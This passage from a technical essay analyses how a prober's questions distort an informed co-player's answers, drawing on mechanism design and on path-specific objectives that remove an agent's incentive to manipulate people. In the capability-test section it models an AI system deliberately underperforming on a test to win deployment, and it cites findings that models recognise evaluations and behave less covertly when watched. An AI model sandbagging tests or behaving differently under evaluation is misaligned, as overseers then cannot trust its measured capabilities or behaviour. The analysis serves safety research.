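A new calculation with the cost function from their example shows what honesty can cost the planner. Suppose producing y units costs the firm y²/2 if it is unproductive and y²/4 if it is productive, and a unit is worth 1 to the planner, net of the cost of raising money. At a bonus of 1, the unproductive firm makes one unit and the productive firm would like to make two. Before counting the fixed sum, the productive firm earns 1 if it makes two units and 0.75 if it makes one, so pretending to be unproductive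 costs it 0.25. If low output convinced the planner that the firm was unproductive, the firm would keep a profit of 0.5 in the second period.

A firm that cares equally about both periods will therefore not reveal its type reliably at this bonus. The cost of concealment rises with the square of the bonus, so the planner would have to offer about 1.41. For a firm that values the second period half as much, a bonus of 1 is enough. Freixas and colleagues found that if the future matters a great deal and the two kinds of firm are very similar, the planner does better to forgo this information and let them produce the same amount.

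Laffont and Tirole found a stronger result for a regulator facing a firm whose efficiency can take any value in a range. If the regulator doesn't commit to second-period terms, no first-period payment scheme makes every type of firm reveal itself. Suppose one did, and a firm pretended that its costs were 0.01 higher than they are. It would gain about 0.01 in the second period, because the regulator would allow for costs it doesn't have. It would lose only an amount proportional to the square of 0.01 in the first period, because its output was already the best choice and small departures from a best choice reduce profit very little. Some small lie is therefore always profitable. With only two types, a firm can't tell a small lie, which is why the planner in the earlier model could make lying unprofitable.

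Firms may still sort themselves into broad groups. Laffont and Tirole showed that if the cost of effort is quadratic and each group covers an unbroken range of efficiencies, the groups' observed costs must differ by at least the discount factor divided by the curvature of the effort cost. The minimum gap is therefore larger when firms care more about the future. A prober facing such a co-player can expect a coarse answer even to a precise question.

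Foresight can also make a co-player exaggerate. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm with a worker in a model by Bengt Holmström. The worker's future pay depends on what competing employers think of him, so he tries to look more able than he is. Whether a co-player exaggerates or understates depends on which answer earns better treatment.

### A question that changes nothing else

The firm-or-yielding example, with new payoffs, can isolate the effect of foresight. The prober can ask the co-player for a small concession without lowering its own payoff, and the request never changes anyone's disposition. A firm co-player always refuses, while a yielding one is inclined to agree and loses 2 if it refuses. A yielding co-player also gets 3 less if the prober later presses instead of sharing.

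A yielding co-player that doesn't think ahead agrees to the request. The prober then presses only against those who agreed, and the answer is worth 2, the same as when the clairvoyant supplied it.

A yielding co-player that does think ahead refuses, because refusing loses it 2 but avoids a loss of 3. The prober now gets the same answer from both types, so it still considers them equally likely and shares. Its payoff is 6, and the answer is worth nothing. The request also leaves the yielding co-player 2 worse off than if the prober had never asked, because the prober would have shared with it anyway.

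An answer can also carry some information but be worth nothing to the prober. Suppose 70 per cent of co-players are yielding. An uninformed prober would press and get an average of 7, and honest answers would raise that to 8.8. If every yielding co-player refused, the prober would press despite the refusals, so they would gain nothing by refusing. If none did, a refusal would persuade the prober to share, so a yielding co-player would gain by refusing. In equilibrium, about 64 per cent of yielding co-players refuse, and the prober presses against a third of those who refuse. A quarter of all co-players agree, which reveals that they are yielding, but the prober would have pressed against them without asking. Against the rest, it does equally well by pressing or sharing, so its average payoff is still 7.

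Howard's clairvoyant gives the same answer however the decision-maker plans to use it, but a co-player's answer may depend on the prober's plans. An ordinary causal diagram doesn't show this dependence, because no arrow can run from a later move back to an earlier response. In the causal games of Hammond and colleagues, the prober's rule for choosing the later move can affect the co-player's rule for responding.

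### When the use of an answer leaves incentives alone

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) gives a condition under which a designer can choose how to use evidence without changing anyone's incentives. In the model, an agent reports private information and then acts, and monitoring produces evidence about the agent. An *information-use policy* determines how much of this evidence enters the public record on which later rewards and permissions depend.

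Tian calls information use *incentive separable* if changing the policy for using information, while the other rules stay fixed, does not change any of the agent's current incentive comparisons. Each one compares honest reporting and obedient action with one way of departing from them. Let ΔV be the agent's expected future payoff after behaving honestly and obediently, minus its expected future payoff after a given departure. Information use is incentive separable if and only if, for every type of agent, public situation and possible departure, ΔV is the same under every available information-use policy. The amount the co-player expects to gain or lose later by misleading the prober must therefore not depend on how the prober uses the evidence.

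The request in the firm-or-yielding example fails this condition. Suppose that with probability q the answer reaches whoever makes the later move, and that this person shares if no answer arrives. A yielding co-player then gets 3q less on average by agreeing than by refusing, so ΔV is −3q and changes with q. If the prober used the answer only to choose a meeting place, and the co-player did not mind where they met, ΔV would be zero under every policy and the condition would hold.

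Tian also gives a case where the condition depends on the shape of the agent's future payoffs. A designer estimates an unknown quantity from a noisy measurement that the agent's current behaviour cannot affect, and may add more noise to the measurement before using it. The added noise makes the estimate vary less but leaves its average unchanged. For example, if the prior and the measurement noise each have variance 1, the estimate has variance ½, and adding noise of variance 2 reduces this to ¼. If ΔV is linear in the estimate, its expected value stays the same and information use is separable, but if ΔV also depends on the square of the estimate, its expected value changes.

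The proof covers Tian's whole class of models, but under restrictive assumptions. The designer commits at the start to both the rules and the information-use policy. All current and later rules stay fixed while the policy varies, and the policy can affect current incentives only through what happens later. The result then follows almost directly from the definition, because the agent's current payoff doesn't depend on evidence that arrives afterwards. A designer can check a probe against this exact condition, but the proof does not show that many realistic probes would meet it.

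Separability is also stricter than a prober needs. In the example, a yielding co-player agrees to the request as long as 3q is at most 2. Raising q from 0 to ⅔ changes its incentives, so information use is not separable, but its answer stays honest throughout.

### When the answer is a performance

Tian applies the framework to an AI system that takes a capability test. The system can perform below its capability but not above it, and underperforming has a cost equal to half the square of the shortfall. A higher score makes later deployment less likely, and the system values deployment. Its best score is its capability minus

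δ × B × ω × ν

or zero if that would be negative. Here δ is the discount factor, B is the value of deployment, ω is the probability that the score becomes public and so affects the decision, and ν is how much each point lowers the chance of deployment. The test always measures performance perfectly. The more often the designer uses the score, the worse the system performs.

Underperformance doesn't always destroy information. If the product above is 0.3, a system with a capability of 0.8 scores 0.5 and one with a capability of 0.6 scores 0.3. A designer who knows the product can add 0.3 to each positive score and recover the capability. This correction doesn't change the system's incentives, because the penalty per point stays the same. But systems with capabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 both score zero, so the designer can't tell them apart. The correction also fails if systems value deployment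 differently, since a low score could then come from low capability or from a strong wish to be deployed.

There is evidence that some language models recognise tests and behave differently during them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human baseline. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. Such a model may therefore look more trustworthy when probed than it would be elsewhere.

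### Evidence the co-player cannot distort

*Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2025) proves a result that seems to conflict with Tian's. In its games, a principal announces how she will respond to each action an agent might take, and the agent knows a fact that she does not. When there are finitely many actions and the fact has two possible values, free information about the fact never raises her expected cost.

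The two results are compatible because they rely on different kinds of evidence. Velicheti and colleagues give the principal a signal that is separate from the agent's action. Its accuracy is fixed before the agent acts, so the agent cannot make it misleading by behaving differently. In Tian's capability test, the agent's performance is the signal. A probe is usually closer to Tian's case, since the prober learns from what the co-player does.

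Velicheti and colleagues also let the agent decide how much the signal reveals. In one example, knowing the fact would lower the principal's expected cost from 2.6 to 1 but raise the agent's from 2.6 to 3, so the agent reveals nothing. In another example, with a different prior and different costs, the agent does best to reveal everything, which lowers the principal's cost from 2 to 1. If she paid for her own measurement instead, she would choose an imperfect one and her cost, including its price, would be 1.88. Asking may thus leave the principal better off than probing when the two sides' interests are close enough. But the agent in these examples commits to a rule for revealing the fact before learning what it is, which a seller who already knows how much she needs the money cannot do.

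### Promising not to use the answer

A prober can make honesty safer by limiting in advance what it will do with the answer. The table compares several policies for the request in the firm-or-yielding example, assuming that the two types are equally likely, that firm co-players always refuse, and that a yielding co-player agrees when it is indifferent.

| What the prober does after a co-player agrees | What a yielding co-player does | Prober's expected payoff |
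|---|---|---|
| Presses every time | Refuses | 6 |
| Presses two times in three, as promised | Agrees | 7.33 |
| Never presses, as promised | Agrees | 6 |
| Pays it 1, then presses every time | Agrees | 7.5 |

If the prober promises never to press, the answer is perfectly informative, but the prober gains nothing from it in this encounter. Promising to press two times in three keeps the answer just as informative and gives the prober 1.33 of the 2 it would have gained from a co-player without foresight. The prober gives up the other 0.67 to keep the answer honest. Paying for the concession works like the planner's higher bonus and is slightly better here than the promise, but it would fail if firm co-players also agreed in order to collect the money.

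In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator who can commit does best not to change the terms in the second period in response to what the firm revealed in the first. For both sides, offering different terms in the two periods is equivalent to a lottery between two sets of terms. Because additional effort becomes steadily more burdensome for the firm, the regulator prefers a suitable average of the two sets to the lottery, and so offers the same terms twice. The firm's pay in each period still depends on what it reveals, and the regulator gives up only the right to tighten the terms afterwards.

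Such promises are hard to keep, because once a yielding co-player has agreed to the request, the prober would gain 4 by pressing when it had promised to share. Laffont and Tirole note that a government cannot bind its successors, and that contracts are costly to write and cannot cover every contingency. But a weaker promise may be enough. Laffont and Tirole cite work by Baron and Besanko in which the firm can reveal its type in the first period when the regulator promises only to treat it fairly in the second and the firm promises to stay.

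A prober could also keep the answer from whoever makes the later move, so that the promise doesn't depend on that person's restraint. The answer could still be useful elsewhere, such as in estimating how many co-players of each type there are. But if it reaches other people whose decisions matter to the co-player, the co-player again has a reason to hide the truth.

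## Scoring a probe as if it had not changed the co-player

A promise not to use an answer limits what the prober does after the probe. A designer can also change what the prober gains from probing, by calculating its reward as if the probe had not changed the co-player's disposition. The calculation still includes everything the prober learned from the probe. A prober trained on this score can benefit from learning but gains nothing by turning a firm co-player into a yielding one.

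Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed the general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). A *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for its effects along chosen causal paths. An *information-only objective* applies this to probes, crediting a probe for what it reveals while holding the co-player's disposition fixed. The paper does not discuss probes, so the information-only objective and all the figures for co-players below are new applications of its method.

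### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a state *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example, since there may be no right way for a designer to rank them, and ranking them may be unethical. In other cases the obstacle is legal. For example, an agent rewarded for moving an asset's price may be manipulating the market. Leaving a delicate state out of the reward does not protect it, because the agent may still change it to achieve something that is rewarded.

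A co-player's disposition is delicate in this sense when the prober should not be the one to set it. The buyer's designer wants the buyer to have no incentive to change how accommodating the seller feels, and does not want to decide how accommodating the seller should feel.

An agent with no stake in the state can still damage it by accident, so the method also needs the state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives fumbling or even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. A single harmful example proves that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove stability.

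### Two versions of the same encounter

Let a be the action the agent is considering, ā a default action and Z the delicate state. The agent's score for a is the expected value of

U(a, Z(ā))

This is a nested counterfactual, calculated from the inside out. Z(ā) is the course the delicate state would have taken under the default action ā. U is the total reward if the agent chooses a, with Z(ā) replacing the actual values of Z. Strictly, the objective is this score minus the reward under the default, but subtracting a constant does not change which action is best.

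In a diagram with several time steps, the designer has to cut more than the arrow from the action to the delicate state. The action also changes the rest of the world, which may change the delicate state one step later, so the designer has to cut those arrows too. Farquhar and colleagues proved that no directed path then leads from the action to the delicate state, which rules out an instrumental control incentive on it.

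They suggest three ways of estimating Z(ā):

| Baseline | What the designer puts in place of the real disposition | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The disposition simulated under a trusted policy, such as one that never probes | The designer can simulate the whole encounter |
| State | The disposition predicted by a rule for how it changes by itself | The designer knows how it normally changes |
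| Fixed | The disposition at the start | It would have changed little anyway |

On a long journey, a fixed baseline would treat a tired driver as if she were still fresh. A state baseline could allow for her tiredness if the designer knows how fast drivers tire. Either way, the baseline must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent could gain by shifting it. Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender that uses a frozen model of the user's original preferences as a fixed baseline.

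The two versions of the encounter must also contain the same co-player, which an early formula does not ensure. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effect Through Some Channel*, developed Chris Olah's idea for an agent that pursues a goal but disregards whatever it achieves through one channel. The formula draws the channel's value from one imagined run and the outcome from a second run with that value imposed. A commenter on the post described an agent that sees a coin land before choosing what to make. If the coin lands heads, somebody will press a button, and the button determines which product is valuable. Under the formula, the agent ignores the coin because the coin it sees is unconnected to the coin in the other run.

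A co-player's type plays the same role as that coin. If the formula draws a new co-player for the imagined case, the real co-player's response is no evidence about the imagined one's disposition, so the formula removes the value of learning as well as the value of steering. Farquhar and colleagues use a formula that keeps all the chance facts the same in the real and imagined cases, so a firm co-player is firm in both and learning its type still helps.

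*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar counterfactual for agents that have to learn their own goal. In its example, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now, so it can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained if the agent had never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by writing in it, but still benefits from finding out what people had intended to write.

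In their simulation, an agent learns from a parent whether to become a banker, which is easy, or a doctor, which is hard. When both parents would answer "doctor", an agent with the ordinary learning rule avoids asking, pursues banking, and earns −0.1 by the correct standard. An agent scored on what its mother would have said if asked earns 0.9. An agent can therefore steer the learning process by refusing to learn, and scoring it on the counterfactual answer removes the reward for that too.

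### A challenge against a question

In the firm-or-yielding example, the challenge lowers the prober's payoff by 1, reveals the co-player's type, and turns a firm co-player into a yielding one with probability 0.8. Suppose the prober could instead ask a question that reveals the type just as well without changing the co-player. The information-only objective scores the probe and the later move together, as if the co-player had the disposition it would have had without the probe.

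| First move | Ordinary reward | Information-only score |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 6 | 6 |
| Challenge, at a cost of 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Question, at a cost of 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Question, at a cost of 1.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With ordinary reward, the prober presses against everyone after a challenge and expects 9 − 1 = 8. Under the information-only score, it gets no credit for pressing against co-players that were firm before the challenge, so its best plan is to share with them, for 8 − 1 = 7. If the question costs 0.5, the prober issues the challenge under ordinary reward and asks the question under the information-only score. Using the information-only score therefore loses the designer 0.5 in payoff but leaves firm co-players unchanged.

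If asking the question lowers the prober's payoff by 1.5, both probers issue the challenge instead. The information-only prober doesn't benefit from changing firm co-players, since it shares with every co-player that was firm before the challenge, but its challenge still changes four out of five of them. Its objective doesn't reward this side effect, but the side effect still occurs whenever the gentler probe lowers the payoff more than the challenge does.

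The information-only prober would also choose the challenge if both probes cost the same but the question were less accurate. For example, if co-players answer truthfully only nine times in ten, the answer is worth 1.5 to the prober instead of 2, and the challenge reveals a co-player's type more reliably.

The objective can also make the prober behave worse than ordinary reward would. Suppose the challenge never softens any co-player but hardens half of the yielding ones. With ordinary reward, the prober declines the challenge and keeps its 6. If it did challenge, pressing against a formerly yielding co-player would bring only 5 on average, so it would share with everyone and get 6 − 1 = 5. The information-only score ignores the hardening and values the challenge at 8 − 1 = 7. This removes the prober's self-interested reason not to provoke co-players, so it makes the challenge and antagonises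 a quarter of them. If it then follows the plan it was scored on, its actual payoff is 4.5, which is 1.5 less than if it had declined.

These results depend on scoring the later move in the same way as the probe. Farquhar and colleagues instead score each action separately, starting from the world as it is when the agent acts, and assume the agent will later do whatever it then finds best. After the original challenge, a prober scored this way would find that nine in ten co-players yield, and would press against all of them. But when it evaluates the challenge beforehand, it holds the co-player's disposition at its original value, so pressing against everyone scores only 5 − 1 = 4. It therefore doesn't issue the challenge, even if asking the question lowers its payoff by 1.5. It would also decline the hardening challenge.

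This protection is accidental and disappears when the side effect is smaller. If the challenge turned a firm co-player with probability 0.4, the later move would be to share with firm types under either scoring method. The challenge would then score 7, beating the question that takes more points to ask, and would turn one co-player in five overall.

### The blocked path and the recommender

Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round always gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward itself but clears the short way.

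An agent with ordinary reward pushes the person aside and collects the 10. The path-specific agent's reward is calculated with the person's position fixed as "on the path", so the short way is never worth taking and the agent goes the long way round for 1. Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a corrected return that subtracts 11 for pushing, a penalty that a designer could not write for a truly delicate state. On this corrected return, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1.

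They then made the agent choose at random a tenth of the time. It occasionally pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short way, because its next decision started from the state after the push. Its average reward rose to 1.43 and its corrected return fell to 0.9. A buyer trained like this would not insult a seller to frighten her, but if it frightened her by accident, it would take the lower price.

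The second experiment used a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Small neural networks recommend articles to ten types of user. Users who like what they see visit more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they are shown. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. Krueger and colleagues found that this selection improved accuracy but also made users' interests change faster and further. Each network learned only to predict the next click, but selection favoured networks whose users had become predictable.

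Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as something the system could fairly try to earn. They changed the selection score to measure how well a network would have done if preferences had followed one of the three baselines. Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

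Preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random, because every article in this simulation changes its reader. They drifted faster under accurate recommendations, which repeatedly show people the same topic. The simulated users were unstable, so removing the incentive could reduce the harm but not end it.

The experiments are good evidence that the method removes a reward for steering when the designer can calculate the counterfactual exactly. They are weaker evidence about probing, because neither agent chose an action to learn about a person, and the designers wrote the rules by which people changed. An informative probe may also resemble an accurate recommendation, in that doing the intended job well causes the change.

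### Adding a penalty for change

A designer could discourage the prober from changing co-players by subtracting a penalty for each one it changes. The original challenge changes 40 per cent of co-players. Under the information-only objective, the challenge scores 0.5 more than the question that costs 1.5, so any penalty above 1.25 per changed co-player makes the prober ask the question. With ordinary reward the gap is 1.5, so the penalty would have to exceed 3.75.

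The difference grows with the stakes. If all the payoffs doubled and the costs of probing stayed the same, ordinary reward would require a penalty above 6.25, because the prober would gain more from changing people's behavior. The information-only objective would still require a penalty above only 1.25, since the penalty has to outweigh only the difference in cost between two equally informative probes. A penalty therefore works better when added to the information-only objective than when used in place of it.

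Penalizing changes also brings back the difficulty that the delicate state was meant to avoid. The designer has to say what counts as a change and how bad each one is, and the right penalty depends on the probe. The penalty must exceed 4 to stop the hardening challenge, because that probe affects fewer co-players and scores one unit more than not probing.

A penalty also restores the prober's stake in the disposition, but now the prober gains by keeping it the same. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often better, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. A prober penalized for every changed mind has a reason to withhold such arguments.

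### When learning runs through the change

The prober learns from the co-player's response to the challenge and influences the co-player by changing its disposition. These two effects follow separate paths from the probe, so a designer can remove one and keep the other.

Some probes reveal a type only by changing a disposition. A manager may have to put an employee under stress to learn how she copes with it. The information then affects the reward through the path probe → disposition → response → later move → reward, which begins with the same arrow as the steering. If the designer cuts that arrow, the imagined employee stays calm and the manager learns nothing from her response about how she copes. If he leaves it, the manager also gains from the stress itself, for example because a worn-out employee accepts worse terms.

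The designer could try to cut further along, at the arrow from disposition to reward. He would then need to know how one employee responds under stress and also how she would have behaved later if nobody had stressed her. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, studied when data can supply such combinations. A variable like her disposition is a *recanting witness*, because it has to take one value along one path and a different value along another. As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the result, if the diagram leaves out no relevant variables, data can identify a path-specific effect exactly when there is no recanting witness. (Farquhar and colleagues quote the theorem with a stray "not" that reverses it, but they apply it correctly.)

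An example shows what the data lack. Suppose that half of all co-players would yield if left alone, that half yield after a certain probe, and that the response shows only the co-player's disposition after the probe. The prober presses if the co-player yields and shares otherwise. The payoffs below leave out what the prober loses by probing.

| What the probe does | Yielding without the probe | Yielding after it | Prober's actual payoff | Information-only score |
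|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nobody | 50% | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| Sets every disposition at random | 50% | 50% | 8 | 5.5 |
| Reverses every disposition | 50% | 50% | 8 | 3 |

An experimenter who probed one random group and left another alone would see the same results in all three cases, because no co-player can be in both groups. But the score ranges from 3 to 8 across those cases. Sharing without a probe gives 6, so the experimenter can't even tell whether the information-only prober should probe.

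Checking that the average disposition stays the same would not help either, since it does so in every row. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar loophole. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, however, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward remains equally likely, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

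Bounds can help if the designer knows roughly how many co-players a probe changes. In the table's example, if the probe changes a fraction δ of them, the score is 8 − 5δ. At a cost of 1, the probe beats sharing without one as long as δ is below 0.2. To show that δ is that small, the designer would have to measure the same co-players before and after the probe without disturbing them, and assume that they would not have changed without the probe.

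Hidden types are a problem even without a recanting witness. The theorem assumes that the data include every common cause, but the prober has not observed the co-player's type, which affects both its response to the challenge and the disposition it would have had without the challenge. To estimate the score for the ordinary challenge, a designer needs either records of co-players whose types were learned in some other way or a strong assumption about how types are revealed.

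Statisticians are still working on the problem, mostly for medical data. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) restates that researchers generally cannot estimate these effects without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) give conditions for estimating a treatment's effect along a path that avoids the witness. Such an estimate would suit a designer whose probe works like the challenge, but in the stressed employee's case it would leave out the learning along with the steering. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) defines path effects differently, so data can identify them even with a recanting witness. A designer who used this definition would have to show separately that the new quantity does not reward steering.

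Farquhar and colleagues note that simulation avoids the problem because the designer knows the rules and can run the same case twice. If the co-player is a program, the designer can copy it, probe one copy and leave the other alone, using the same random numbers for both. But a designer who can copy the actual co-player could also let the prober learn from the copy and never touch the original. The objective is therefore mainly useful for training a prober on simulated co-players before it meets real ones, and it protects the real ones only to the extent that probing changes them in the same way it changed the simulated ones.

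### Influence without an incentive

A learned model can reintroduce steering even when the diagram has no path for it. *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a game company whose program chooses opponents for new players. A player who loses to somebody with an expensive mace tends to overrate maces and buy one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers have the program predict purchases as if the match had not changed how each player ranks the weapons.

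The match also teaches the player how to use a mace. Players may buy maces because they overrate them or because they know how to use them, and the program's data fit both explanations equally well, since everyone who has learned to use a mace also overrates it. If the program adopts the second explanation, resetting the rankings doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching new players against maces. The data could distinguish the two explanations only if they included a player who had learned the skill but kept his old ranking, which never happens.

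Everitt and his co-authors replied to the post that the absence of a control incentive was never meant to rule out influence, which may still occur as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater, because the program can learn to act as if it were aiming at the rankings. His point is the more serious one for a designer who intends to train on the counterfactual score, because that score is then wrong.

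A prober could make the same mistake. Suppose a challenge softens a co-player's tone of voice whenever it softens her disposition, and the prober's model uses her tone to predict whether pressing will succeed. If the scoring holds her disposition fixed but lets her tone change, the challenge would still score 9 − 1 = 8, as it does under ordinary reward, and the prober would choose it over the question, which has a penalty of 0.5. The designer has to hold fixed everything that indicates the change in her disposition, while still letting whatever indicates her type vary.

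*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey and colleagues, 2020), which Armstrong and Gorman were criticising, suggests that a recommender could learn people's original opinions from data in which each user saw only one item. One commenter thought this would work but would severely limit the useful training data. The equivalent for probes is a model trained on co-players that nobody has challenged before. Such a model would reflect less of the prober's own influence, but it would also have less training data.

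### The loss of cooperation

In some encounters, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent behaves well only because its moves influence others. If a designer treats the partner's disposition as delicate and holds it fixed whenever the agent scores a move, defecting scores higher in every round. Over ten rounds against grim trigger, the agent expects a total of 50 because it assumes its partner will never retaliate, but it gets 14, while cooperating would have earned 30. Two such agents would defect from the start and get 10 each.

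Krueger and colleagues used a game of this kind to test whether agents pursue incentives that their designers meant to hide. The agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its present reward by ½ and raises its next one by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set their agents to maximize only the present reward. They counted defection as a pass because it meant the incentive had stayed hidden, even though always defecting earns less than always cooperating.

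Some agents failed the test by cooperating. One kind used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and gave no weight to future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, and it credited the present move with the reward from the previous one. Removing a reward for influence from the objective therefore does not guarantee that a trained agent will ignore its influence.

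Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner inherits the effects of its actions. This greatly reduced cooperation in the test but did not work well in their recommender simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it there, it slowed the drift at first but led to more drift by the end.

A designer who wants to keep cooperation could apply the information-only score only to designated probes and use ordinary reward for everything else. An agent playing against grim trigger would then have its usual reason to cooperate in most rounds. However, a test defection would be scored as if the partner had never noticed it, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. Cooperating yields only 30, so the agent would test its partner even if it already knew the partner's type. Its actual total, including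 the test round, would be at most 14.

The designer would also have to find every action that steers. In the firm-or-yielding example, suppose he designates the challenge as a probe only when the prober watches the reaction. The prober can then issue the challenge without watching, collect the ordinary reward of 9 − 1 = 8, and do better than by asking the question that carries a 0.5 penalty. Designation works best where probes are easy to recognise and have no other use, as with a fixed list of test questions.

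It may be better to decide which influence is acceptable before choosing what to hold fixed. Farquhar and colleagues did this when they let the recommender earn loyalty but not shape preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer might allow the agent to keep a partner cooperative by treating it well, and object only to changing the rule the partner follows. That would preserve cooperation with grim trigger, which never changes its rule, but it would also permit every kind of pressure that works through a partner's existing rule. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what counts as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and it has to be made before their formula can be applied.

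### More recent objectives

A brief, unsystematic literature search found no objective from 2025 or 2026 designed for probing co-players. The closest work it found was *MONA* (2025), which presents a method for stopping agents from exploiting flaws in their reward over many steps. A MONA agent receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of each action, and no credit for what happens later. The paper proves that such an agent has no control incentive on later states, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on all of them.

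A probe's benefits come later, so a MONA agent would probe only if the overseer approved of probing. The overseer would have to judge how much of the benefit came from learning about the co-player and how much from changing it, which is the calculation that the information-only objective is meant to make explicit. The agent also still has an incentive to control the state that its action immediately produces. If a challenge changes a co-player at once, and the immediate reward or the overseer's approval depends on the co-player's compliance, the agent gains by changing it.
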